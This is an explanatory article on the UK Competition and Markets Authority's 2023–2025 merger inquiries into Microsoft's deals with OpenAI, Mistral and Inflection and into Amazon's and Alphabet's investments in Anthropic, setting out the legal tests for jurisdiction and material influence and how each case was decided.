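# UK merger inquiries into the AI partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google

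## What counts as a merger in UK law, and how hiring Inflection's staff became one

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's competition regulator and reviews mergers. Between December 2023 and March 2025 it examined five deals between large technology companies and developers of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Three were Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Mistral AI, a French developer; and Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot named Pi. The other two were investments by Amazon and by Google's parent, Alphabet, in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. None of the five was a takeover in the everyday sense, so the CMA had to decide whether it had the power to review them before it could consider whether they did harm. It found that it had that power only over Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

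The CMA had been studying foundation models since 2023. "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in remarks published on 11 April 2024. *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update paper the CMA released the same day, counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. The CMA accepted that independent developers might be unable to succeed without such deals, since many get their compute (the specialised computing capacity needed to train and run models) from a large cloud provider. But it warned that incumbents might use partnerships "to quash competitive threats", and that companies might have structured some partnerships to escape merger control. A longer *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) followed on 16 April.

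The law firm Cooley noted in *CMA Reports Signal Tighter Scrutiny of AI Model Markets* (2024) that the CMA was also concerned about "acqui-hires", acquisitions made mainly to obtain talent. The update paper had already mentioned Microsoft's recruitment of Inflection's chief executive as an example of competition for expertise. The CMA said it would step up merger reviews partly to find out which kinds of arrangement the existing rules covered, so the five inquiries also served as test cases.

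The CMA began the first of these inquiries, the *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), with a call for comments in December 2023. In April 2024 it invited comments on three more deals, as the technology law society SCL reported in *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). The CMA examined these in the *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), the *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) and a review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed CMA investigation into partnership between Amazon and Anthropic* gives the date that review closed. The last inquiry was the *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

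| Deal | Comments invited | Formal launch | Decision | Outcome | Deciding ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/OpenAI | 8 December 2023 | 4 March 2025 | 5 March 2025 | Found not to qualify | No move from material influence to de facto control |
| Microsoft/Mistral | 24 April 2024 | 16 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Found not to qualify | No material influence |
| Microsoft/Inflection | 24 April 2024 | 16 July 2024 | 4 September 2024 | Relevant merger situation; cleared | No realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition |
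| Amazon/Anthropic | 24 April 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 27 September 2024 | Found not to qualify | Neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test met |
| Alphabet/Anthropic | 30 July 2024 | 24 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | Found not to qualify | No material influence |

"Found not to qualify" means that the CMA concluded it had no jurisdiction, not that it found the deal harmless. The formal launch dates are also a poor guide to how long the CMA worked on a case, because it gathers much of its information beforehand. The OpenAI inquiry formally lasted one day, but the work took about fifteen months.

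### The conditions for jurisdiction

Companies do not have to notify a merger in the UK, as the CMA's *Mergers how they are investigated* explains, and the CMA can call in a deal that nobody has told it about. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, though, it can review only a "relevant merger situation", and the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* sets out the three conditions for one. Two or more enterprises must cease to be distinct. The deal must meet either a turnover test or a share of supply test. If the deal is already complete, any reference for in-depth investigation must come within four months of completion, or of the material facts coming to the CMA's notice if that is later.

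Enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or common control, and control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to materially influence a company's commercial policy, which covers its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve its commercial objectives. The second is de facto control, where the acquirer can determine that policy without holding a controlling legal interest. The highest is a controlling interest, ordinarily more than half of the votes. An acquirer can create a new relevant merger situation each time it moves up a level.

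When the CMA decided the 2024 cases, the turnover test required the target to have UK turnover above £70 million. The share of supply test required the parties together to supply or acquire at least 25% of some description of goods or services in the UK, and the deal to increase that share. The increase, called the increment, can be tiny. The CMA may choose any reasonable description of the goods or services and any suitable measure, so the 25% doesn't have to be a share of an economically meaningful market.

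From 1 January 2025, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* raised the turnover threshold to £100 million. It also limited the share of supply test to mergers in which at least one of the enterprises has UK turnover above £10 million. This excludes mergers between small firms from the test, but it still covers a large firm's purchase of a small one because the buyer's turnover alone is enough.

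The Act also introduced a "hybrid" test. One party must have at least a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, while the other needs only a UK connection, such as customers in the country. The merger does not have to increase that share. The law firm Travers Smith says in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* that the test is meant to catch "killer acquisitions", in which an incumbent buys a young rival to remove it, and mergers between companies that do not compete directly. Deals completed before 2025 stay under the old thresholds, according to A&O Shearman's *U.K. merger control reforms*. The law firm Ashurst reports that the CMA has since revised its guidance on material influence and share of supply, and that the government announced in October 2025 that it would consult on legislation to make both tests more certain.

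Once it has jurisdiction, the CMA looks for a substantial lessening of competition. The CMA's *Mergers* (2025) describes two phases, the second with a higher standard of proof. In Phase 1, the CMA must refer the deal to Phase 2, subject to some exceptions, if there is a realistic prospect of such harm. In Phase 2, a group of independent panel members decides whether harm is more likely than not. None of the five AI deals reached Phase 2.

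### What Microsoft took from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 to build what they called a personal AI for everyone. The company trained its own foundation models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free companion chatbot that it promoted as much for its emotional intelligence as for its accuracy. Microsoft had invested in Inflection's fundraising rounds and given it a line of credit.

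On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's staff. They turned out to be almost the entire team. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes a package of agreements around the hiring:

- Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Most of their colleagues accepted offers too.
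- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the recruitment.
- Microsoft enlarged Inflection's credit line and lifted restrictions on how the company could spend it.
- Under a transition services agreement, Microsoft lent some of the former Inflection engineers back to their old company to give it technical support.

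The CMA removed the sums from the published decision. Press reports put the payment to Inflection at $650 million, according to Silicon UK's *UK CMA Seeks Feedback On Microsoft, Amazon AI Partnerships*. Inflection kept its name, its products and ownership of its intellectual property, and its new chief executive turned the company towards business customers.

### Bare assets or an enterprise

The legal dispute was over the first condition. Under the Enterprise Act, an enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", whatever legal entity carries them on. A collection of "bare assets" does not normally qualify. The leading authority is a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a cross-Channel ferry operator that had gone into liquidation. Eurotunnel had bought its ships, and a cooperative of former SeaFrance employees crewed them. The Court upheld the finding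 that Eurotunnel and the cooperative had acquired an enterprise, even though the ferries had stopped sailing months before the purchase.

The CMA drew two questions from that judgment. The first was whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have got by acquiring the same assets separately on the open market. If so, the second was whether the extra benefit came from Inflection's previous use of those assets together. If the answer to both is yes, the buyer has acquired some economic continuity with the old business. Merger law does not cover a buyer that has only acquired factors of production, for example by hiring people or buying equipment.

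Microsoft argued that it fell on the second side. It said that people had chosen to resign and had accepted individual offers, none of which depended on anyone else's acceptance. Nobody knew in advance how many would come, and some stayed or went elsewhere. Microsoft said the licence was there only to let the recruits use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. I think most readers would agree that Microsoft's best point was about what stayed behind.

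Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone, so it controlled its own commercial future. Microsoft cited as further proof Inflection's August 2024 announcement that it would cap free use of Pi while it built its business offering.

The CMA relied mainly on the words "part of the activities". It was enough for one part of Inflection's work to have moved to Microsoft, even if Microsoft did not control everything Inflection had done or take over its whole business model. The CMA identified that part as the development of consumer AI products. The former Inflection team now worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, but board papers and other internal documents persuaded the CMA that the team was continuing its earlier plans there. Microsoft had gained a group with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" that was ready to start at once.

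Inflection's retention of its intellectual property mattered less to the CMA because foundation models and chatbots quickly become outdated, so the rights to them soon lose their value without people who can keep developing them. The transition services agreement is consistent with this, since Inflection had nominally kept the business but needed help from staff who had left.

The CMA held that it made no decisive difference whether employment contracts transferred automatically or staff resigned and signed new ones. The waiver was a precondition of Microsoft's offers, so the departures followed an agreement with Inflection. The CMA dealt less convincingly with the fact that the offers were not linked to one another. It replied, correctly, that Microsoft's willingness to hire people individually was consistent with a competitive market for AI staff, but that willingness is also consistent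 with Microsoft's claim that it valued the recruits as individuals. The evidence that could settle the point, including what Microsoft's board thought it was buying, is largely redacted in the published decision.

### A share of supply that depended on ChatGPT

Inflection's UK turnover was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test. It chose chatbots as the service and measured shares by visits to their websites from the UK in February 2024, the month before the deal. The figures, from the web analytics firm SimilarWeb, covered 14 chatbots. They left out visits through mobile apps, but the CMA considered them a reasonable proxy.

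On this measure Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of visits, nearly all of them to ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's on the basis that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, although its separate inquiry into that partnership was still open. Copilot and Inflection's Pi each drew no more than 5% of visits, so without ChatGPT the combined share could not have exceeded 10%, and the CMA would have needed another measure to reach 25%.

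Microsoft also objected to the increment, arguing that employees have no share of supply and that neither Pi nor its users had moved to Microsoft. The CMA replied that the enterprise Microsoft acquired had supplied chatbots through Pi before the deal and now did so through its work on Copilot, so visits to Pi just before the deal were the best available measure of that enterprise's strength. This is the most strained step in the decision, because it credits Microsoft with an audience that stayed with Inflection. The step is defensible because the CMA has wide discretion over how to measure supply. It would probably have been unnecessary under the hybrid test introduced in 2025, since ChatGPT's share alone was far above 33%.

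### Why the CMA cleared the deal

After finding that it had jurisdiction, the CMA examined two theories of harm. Both concerned horizontal unilateral effects, in which the loss of a rival may allow the merged company to raise prices or let quality and innovation slip.

The first theory of harm was about consumer chatbots. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 in the SimilarWeb data, well behind the ninth, and its share stayed roughly flat from January to April 2024 while many rivals grew. Microsoft's internal documents contained regular comparisons with other competitors but few mentions of Inflection. Some rival developers told the CMA that Inflection was one of many competitors, and others did not know its products well enough to comment.

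Inflection claimed that its chatbot, Pi, differed from others mainly in its emotional intelligence. Pi's underlying model scored about as well as many competitors' models on standard benchmarks, but there was no objective way to measure emotional intelligence. Several competitors said other chatbots had it too, and opinion was split on whether it would matter more in future. The CMA concluded that rivals could easily copy Pi's features if users came to value them.

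The CMA had strong evidence about the present but thinner evidence about what Inflection might have become, which is harder to judge in a young market. It could have found harm to innovation without showing that Inflection's future products would have succeeded. It considered whether the company could have grown into a serious rival and decided this was unlikely, citing the difficulties Inflection faced in carrying out its plans. Most of the detail on those difficulties is missing from the public version of the decision, and outside companies offered no evidence either way on whether Pi could have become stronger. Suleyman, by then a Microsoft executive, was among those who briefed the CMA on Inflection's earlier business. The CMA said it had tested the evidence rigorously and taken account of the context in which it was produced.

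The second theory was about foundation models for business customers. Inflection had been preparing an "AI studio" to supply companies with models adapted to their needs, and its website offered a waiting list. The project had barely started. Few of Inflection's internal documents discussed it, and those that did treated it as secondary to personal AI. One potential customer had considered testing Inflection's model but thought rivals were developing faster, and another saw nothing that made the model stand out. The CMA found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition on either theory, and cleared the deal on 4 September 2024.

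The CMA treated the team as valuable enough to be the core of a business, but then found that Inflection had no strong capacity for innovation compared with its competitors. These findings are in some tension, though both can be true, since a buyer may value a team that poses no competitive threat. Both theories of harm concerned the loss of Inflection as a competitor, and did not address the risk, raised in the CMA's own April paper, that large companies might gather up skilled staff as a scarce input.

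### How far the ruling reaches into ordinary recruitment

Under this decision, hiring a star researcher, or ten engineers from ten different companies, is unlikely to count as a merger, because no group that worked as a unit has moved. The SeaFrance judgment expressly allows a company to grow by hiring on the open market. But hiring may count as a merger when a group arrives together and resumes the same work.

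The CMA wrote that Inflection's core team and its know-how would have been enough on their own to support its finding, and that the licence to Inflection's intellectual property reinforced the conclusion. It also said that the finding did not require the acquisition of Inflection's computing clusters. The law firm Linklaters, in *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024), read the finding more narrowly, as resting on the transfer of the team combined with access to the intellectual property. On the CMA's reasoning, a company that takes a whole team cannot rely on avoiding a licence to stay outside the merger rules.

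The CMA set no minimum number of people or proportion of the workforce, so it is unclear whether hiring half a team would count as a merger, or hiring a whole team and giving it different work. Almost any group of colleagues has shared know-how and established ways of working, so these alone cannot distinguish a merger from ordinary recruitment. The distinction has to depend mainly on whether the team continues the same work. Inflection was also paid for a waiver, which does not happen in ordinary poaching, but the CMA did not make the old employer's consent a requirement.

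Until 2025, a company that hired another firm's team had a second defence, because the share of supply test was met only if the team added to the company's share. The hybrid test removes that defence for a buyer with a third of any UK market and turnover above £350 million, whenever the team's old business had a UK connection. Whether such a buyer has hired people or acquired an enterprise now depends almost entirely on how much of its former work the team continues.

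## When an investor and supplier has material influence: Mistral and Anthropic

Mistral and Anthropic kept their staff and continued to run their own businesses, so the question of what counts as an enterprise did not arise. The CMA instead considered whether a large company that funded a developer, rented it compute and distributed its models had gained material influence over the developer's commercial policy. It found that Microsoft had not gained such influence over Mistral, nor Google over Anthropic, and it did not decide the question for Amazon and Anthropic.

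### Votes, board seats and contracts

The CMA's revised guidance names three main sources of influence, of which votes are the most familiar. Shareholders in a UK company must approve some major decisions by special resolution. An investor with more than 25% of the votes can generally block such a resolution, and so could stop the company from raising money for a new venture, for example, or selling important assets. A smaller stake may have the same effect if few other shareholders vote. One of the CMA's examples is BSkyB's acquisition of 17.9% of ITV, a rival broadcaster. Stakes below 15% rarely confer influence without other significant factors, but the CMA (2025) refused requests to make that threshold a safe harbour.

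Board seats are another source of influence, although the right to appoint a single director or observer is unlikely to be enough. The last source is money and contracts, since a lender may be able to threaten to call in its loan unless the company follows a particular policy, and a supplier or consultant may have similar leverage. The CMA also considers whether other shareholders tend to follow an investor because of its expertise and standing.

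The test is wide because the CMA weighs these factors together and needs to show only that the investor could influence policy, even if it has never tried. Ordinary protections for minority shareholders, such as the right to receive information or to sell their shares, do not normally count.

### The dependency test

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) applied these ideas to foundation models for the first time. A contract to supply a developer with compute may confer material influence if it makes the developer dependent on the supplier and that dependence lets the supplier materially influence the developer's commercial policy.

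The CMA looked for exclusivity that locks the developer in and for terms that restrict its commercial freedom, such as limits on how it exploits its intellectual property or a requirement to get the supplier's consent before taking certain actions. The CMA applied the same test to distribution, because cloud platforms where business customers choose between models could become an important route to market.

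Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* concluded that a company might gain material influence without owning any shares. Another law firm, Weil, read the decision to mean that an exclusive supply contract that locks in a developer could be enough. A 2013 judgment from an early round of the SeaFrance litigation limits that reading. It was given by the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears challenges to merger decisions. The CMA interprets the judgment to mean that economic dependence, exclusivity and close relations are not enough, even together, unless they give the acquirer an ability to influence strategic commercial decisions.

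When the CMA consulted on its new guidance in 2025, the law firm Clifford Chance complained, fairly, that this was circular, since it amounts to saying that dependence confers influence when it confers influence. The CMA responded by adding an example. A contract that makes the target buy all or most of an important input from the acquirer may confer influence if the acquirer could threaten to withdraw the input unless the target pursues a particular policy. Consent rights can also confer influence, and the CMA said that a contractual veto over strategic decisions may be enough by itself. It declined to give more detail about the terms it had examined in the AI cases, saying they were very specific to the industry.

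### Mistral: a small stake and a modest share of compute

Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership in February 2024. Mistral committed to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for some of its compute and to offer its main commercial models there. The two companies also planned to explore joint research. Microsoft lent Mistral €15 million by buying convertible bonds, which turn into shares when Mistral next raises equity.

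Microsoft bought an eighth of Mistral's €120 million bond issue, less than Nvidia did. At Mistral's valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft's bonds would convert into less than 1% of the company. The CMA found that Microsoft would have no power to block special resolutions, no veto and no seat on the board. Other shareholders, whose names the CMA removed from the published text, held an absolute majority of the votes.

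The contracts gave Microsoft little more influence over Mistral. Azure accounted for a relatively small share of the compute Mistral had contracted for, and Mistral would get most of its compute elsewhere for nearly the whole term. The agreement did not require Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for its decisions. It also let Mistral distribute its models through other companies, and Mistral did. Its most advanced model, Mistral Large, appeared on Mistral's own platform and on Azure on 26 February 2024, and by mid-May customers could also get it through Amazon's Bedrock service and the data company Snowflake. The CMA also thought the possible research projects were unlikely to give Microsoft influence.

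This was an easy case, and it shows what the CMA looks for but not how much influence counts as material. The CMA withheld the percentage of Mistral's compute that came from Microsoft, so other developers can't compare their own dependence with Mistral's.

### Google's side letter with Anthropic

Google had a much stronger position. It had invested in Anthropic repeatedly and was a major supplier of compute, and its Gemini models competed with Claude. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) omits the size of the stake, but the technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted a New York Times report on court filings that put it at 14%, capped at 15%.

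Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and its notes could convert only into more non-voting shares. Google had no right to a board seat. Some of Anthropic's directors are elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

Google had a side letter with Anthropic, a private agreement that the companies first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024. It gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, along with other rights that the CMA redacted from its published decision. The CMA first learned of these rights on 18 April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon's deal with Anthropic.

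The four-month limit for referring a completed deal can run from when the CMA learns the material facts. Weil argued that the CMA had used the side letter to restart that period for investments the press had widely reported in 2023. If so, publicity about a partnership would not protect companies that had kept part of the agreement private.

But this is Weil's inference. The CMA recorded when it learned of the rights but did not apply the time limit, which it did not need to do once it found no influence. If the four months ran from 18 April and nothing extended them, they would have ended in August, before the formal investigation began in October. The August revision of the letter may therefore have affected whether the CMA was still within the limit.

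### Why the consultation rights did not suffice

The CMA accepted that consultation rights could in principle give an investor influence, or contribute to it. But other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, and their interests in the company's direction would not necessarily match Google's. The CMA also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. It reasoned similarly about Google's expertise and standing, because Amazon had plenty of both and most other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical knowledge of their own.

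The point about other investors is weaker than it looks, because UK law allows several parties to hold material influence over one company at the same time. A similar right held by Amazon therefore does not cancel Google's. Amazon and Google also share some interests, since both sell cloud computing and develop their own foundation models. There may be strategies that neither would want Anthropic to pursue.

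The internal documents are better evidence, though not conclusive. The legal test is about what Google could do, and a company that drops a plan because a large investor would dislike it may leave no record. The CMA lists such caution as a relevant factor. Still, Google had held rights under the side letter for about two years, and the CMA had read a significant volume of documents from both companies. If Google's advice had carried special weight, some sign of it would probably have appeared.

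US Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that consultation rights in the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google might let the cloud companies influence AI developers, but that the companies had used those rights to varying degrees.

### Why two suppliers were better than one

The CMA then considered Google as a supplier and a source of funds. It concluded that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on any one company. In 2023 Anthropic used Amazon as its primary cloud provider and Google for some of its needs. It distributed Claude through its own services, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and it kept raising money from a range of investors.

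The CMA accepted that one or both suppliers could have material influence even if their contracts were non-exclusive. It went back to the internal documents and found a great deal of contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly technical and about carrying out the compute and distribution agreements. Those agreements gave Google no consent rights that would let it influence Anthropic's commercial policy.

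The published decision contains no estimate of how long Anthropic would have needed to replace Google's compute. This omission matters because a second supplier protects a developer only if it can take over the first one's work. Anthropic was running Claude partly on Google's chips. The FTC noted that software for one type of AI chip does not necessarily work with another, and that developers can use the chips Google and Amazon design only through those companies' clouds.

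A "non-exclusive" partnership can also include restrictive terms. The FTC, which did not name the companies, reported that in at least one partnership the developer in effect could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A developer under such a term can be free to sell through anyone but still lose some control over when and how it sells. The CMA's published reasoning on Google does not discuss terms of this kind.

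Anthropic has since added suppliers and arranged for much more computing capacity. In its May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed recent agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts from Google and the chip maker Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's processors. The CMA's 2024 decision covered the Google partnership only "in its current form", so it would not prevent the CMA from examining a new agreement.

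### Amazon: the same question, unanswered

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic through two notes that could convert into non-voting shares, one for $1.25 billion in September 2023 and one for $2.75 billion in March 2024. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's own chips and work with Amazon on later versions. Anthropic also committed to offering its models on Bedrock long term and licensed them for use in Amazon's services. The supply, distribution and licensing arrangements were all non-exclusive. Like Google, Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and it could raise concerns with Anthropic.

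The CMA said that such agreements and rights could, in principle, contribute to material influence. Amazon consistently denied having such influence. The CMA did not decide the question because the deal met neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test. Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year did not exceed £70 million. To assess share of supply, the CMA collected information from the two companies and others, tried various measures and descriptions of goods and services, and found no basis on which the test was met.

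| | Microsoft/Mistral | Alphabet/Anthropic | Amazon/Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | None at the time; under 1% of shares if the bonds convert | None; notes convert to non-voting shares | None from the notes, which convert to non-voting shares |
| Board rights | None | None | Not discussed in the published decision |
| Compute | Modest share of Mistral's total | Non-exclusive; a major supplier | Non-exclusive; primary cloud provider |
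| Distribution | Non-exclusive, on Azure | Non-exclusive, on Vertex AI | Non-exclusive, on Bedrock |
| Consultation rights | None mentioned in the published decision | Yes, in a side letter | Yes |
| Deciding ground | No material influence | No material influence; share of supply left open | Turnover and share of supply tests not met; influence left open |

The CMA issued the two Anthropic decisions less than eight weeks apart. In each, it stopped once one condition for jurisdiction had failed. The failed condition differed, most likely because Google and Anthropic offered two of the world's leading foundation models. The CMA considered whether that overlap might satisfy the share of supply test, then found it could decide the Google case on material influence.

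Alphabet/Anthropic is therefore the more useful guide to material influence. An investor probably does not have material influence if it has no votes, board seats or vetoes, its consultation rights are shared with others, its supply contracts are not exclusive, and the internal documents are as unremarkable as they were in that case. The decision does not establish whether Google and Anthropic had a combined 25% share of supply.

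In Amazon/Anthropic, the CMA decided only that the deal missed the thresholds in force in 2024, so the decision does not show that Amazon lacked material influence over Anthropic. This is the more awkward of the two gaps because Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, which makes a stronger case for treating Amazon as a supplier Anthropic depended on. If the companies struck a new deal and Amazon met the share and turnover conditions of the 2025 hybrid test, material influence could become the deciding issue.

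Clifford Chance asked the CMA to explain how convertible notes and non-voting shares might contribute to material influence. In its revised guidance, the CMA sets no rule for either. But it accepts that a developer may depend so heavily on an investor's money that the investor gains influence without formal governance rights, for example through regular engagement with senior management.

### A developer with one supplier and no powerful investor

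Mistral and Anthropic each had several suppliers, and in all three cases the supplier was also an investor. The dependency test is harder to apply when a developer rents all its compute from one cloud provider that owns no shares in it, and the developer's investors have only ordinary minority protections.

If the developer picked one provider for convenience and could switch to another within weeks, a threat to cut it off would have little effect, and the CMA would have no good reason to find material influence.

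Suppose instead that the contract bars the developer from using any other provider for five years, and that no rival has spare capacity. The developer is now dependent on the provider, but under the 2013 ruling the CMA would still have to show how the provider could use that dependence to influence the developer's strategy. A provider that must deliver the compute whatever the developer does with its models has little leverage until the contract comes up for renewal. It would have much more if it could end the contract at short notice, or if the developer had to ask it for more capacity before training each new model.

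The provider must also be able to afford to cut off the developer. The FTC found that one cloud company saw limited risk in building infrastructure for its AI partner because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. A provider in that position could carry out the threat at fairly low cost.

A clause requiring the provider's consent before the developer sells its models through a rival cloud would make material influence much easier to establish, because the provider could veto a strategic decision. The CMA has said that such a veto may be enough by itself.

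Without such a clause, the outcome is hard to predict. Many ordinary businesses have a supplier they could not quickly replace, and several respondents to the 2025 consultation warned that a broad test would catch normal commercial contracts. The CMA says it is more likely to treat contracts as relevant when the supplier also has a shareholding, so a provider with no stake would probably not be found to have material influence unless there were evidence that it could use the supply as a threat. None of the five inquiries tested this, because even Microsoft, OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier, was also a major investor in it.

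In January 2026 the government announced plans to restrict the CMA to a list of criteria when assessing material influence. The list still includes commercial and financial arrangements, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The law firm Macfarlanes concluded in Mondaq's *Refining the UK competition regime* that the CMA would still have had grounds to open its AI partnership inquiries under the new list.

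## Microsoft and OpenAI: the line between influence and control

Microsoft's position at OpenAI was much stronger than Google's or Amazon's at Anthropic. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, had for years been its exclusive supplier of compute, and held an exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA believed that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, and Microsoft agreed. Yet on 5 March 2025 the CMA found that the partnership did not qualify for review.

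The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that there was no relevant merger situation for the CMA to review. Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the CMA had run out of time to review how Microsoft acquired it. Microsoft could therefore create a new relevant merger situation only by gaining de facto control, the ability to determine OpenAI's commercial policy. The evidence showed "a high level of material influence" but not that ability. The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about the evidence and which version of the changing partnership it described.

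### Why the CMA did not act in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary that July. The CMA team that looks for mergers nobody has notified saw no case for an investigation in 2019. AI was at a much earlier stage then, and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK.

Microsoft sent the team a briefing note on 1 February 2023, after investing another $10 billion in OpenAI under new agreements. The CMA again decided not to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably held material influence since July 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

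The first of these decisions was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. A company with no UK sales would have failed the turnover test, and any UK supply for the share of supply test would have been hard to find. Even the hybrid test introduced in 2025 might not have covered the investment, because OpenAI would still have needed some connection with the UK.

By February 2023 ChatGPT had been public for about two months and the sums were far larger, but the law gave the CMA few grounds to intervene. The CMA explained that material influence ranges from influence that is only just material to influence that falls just short of control. A company can move from one end of that range to the other without creating a new merger. An investor that gains some influence over a start-up before it has any UK customers can therefore deepen that influence for years, and the CMA can step in only if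 the investor reaches control.

### What counts as determining policy

An investor with material influence may be able to block a proposal, for example through a veto, while one with de facto control can decide what the company does. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* adds that the investor must be able to do this unilaterally. The CMA now lists the budget, business plans, major investments and choice of senior managers as part of a company's policy.

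The CMA looks at the same kinds of evidence for material influence and for control, and it admits that there is no "bright line" between the factors that give each. Macfarlanes point out that an investor's expertise, for example, can help establish either. The difference is one of degree, so the CMA had to find out how often Microsoft got its way and on what subjects.

### Thirteen billion dollars and no board seat

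Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three rounds between 2019 and 2023, and added an undisclosed sum in October 2024. It got few formal powers in return. The 2023 agreements limited investors' voting rights to the usual financial protections, and left strategy and management to a company that OpenAI's nonprofit parent owned and controlled. They also gave Microsoft no right to appoint a director. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it appoint one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did.

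Internal documents showed more influence than the formal rights suggested. The CMA found that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. Its examples include one from before the companies signed the 2023 agreements and a strategy paper that senior Microsoft managers prepared in August 2023. The CMA removed the substance of both from the published text.

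The CMA then listed signs that this influence had limits. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, and all but one were independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and other investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks.

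OpenAI's new funding is stronger evidence than its board changes that Microsoft's influence has weakened. Losing a board observer changes little because observers cannot vote, and a larger board restrains Microsoft only if the directors are willing to refuse it. A developer that can raise billions elsewhere is less exposed to any one investor's threat to withhold money.

### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

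The CMA opened its inquiry because of events over five days in November 2023. On 17 November the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed its president, Greg Brockman, as a director. Microsoft was told less than an hour before the public announcement.

Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) also said that he looked forward to getting to know Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed the next morning that it would hire any of them who wanted to come. By that evening Altman had his job back, and most of the old board was leaving.

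If Microsoft had been able to choose OpenAI's chief executive, that would have been strong evidence that it controlled the company. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events", for several reasons. Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with the partnership, and the board had not consulted Microsoft about it. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. Microsoft gave its views on the new board only indirectly, through Altman, and its role was "not decisive".

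Microsoft's support helped make the staff's threat credible, because the company had jobs for them. Four months later, Microsoft showed it could carry out such a plan by hiring nearly all of Inflection's team. But Microsoft could use the threat only because the staff wanted Altman back. It could not have used it to install a chief executive they opposed, which someone who controls a company can normally do.

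Evidence about the new board became public in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft went to trial in California. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of its charitable purpose. According to GeekWire, Altman and three Microsoft executives had discussed possible directors by text message on 21 November 2023. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board.

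That evening Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky a proposition". Altman said he would accept Summers to reach a deal, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Summers joined the board.

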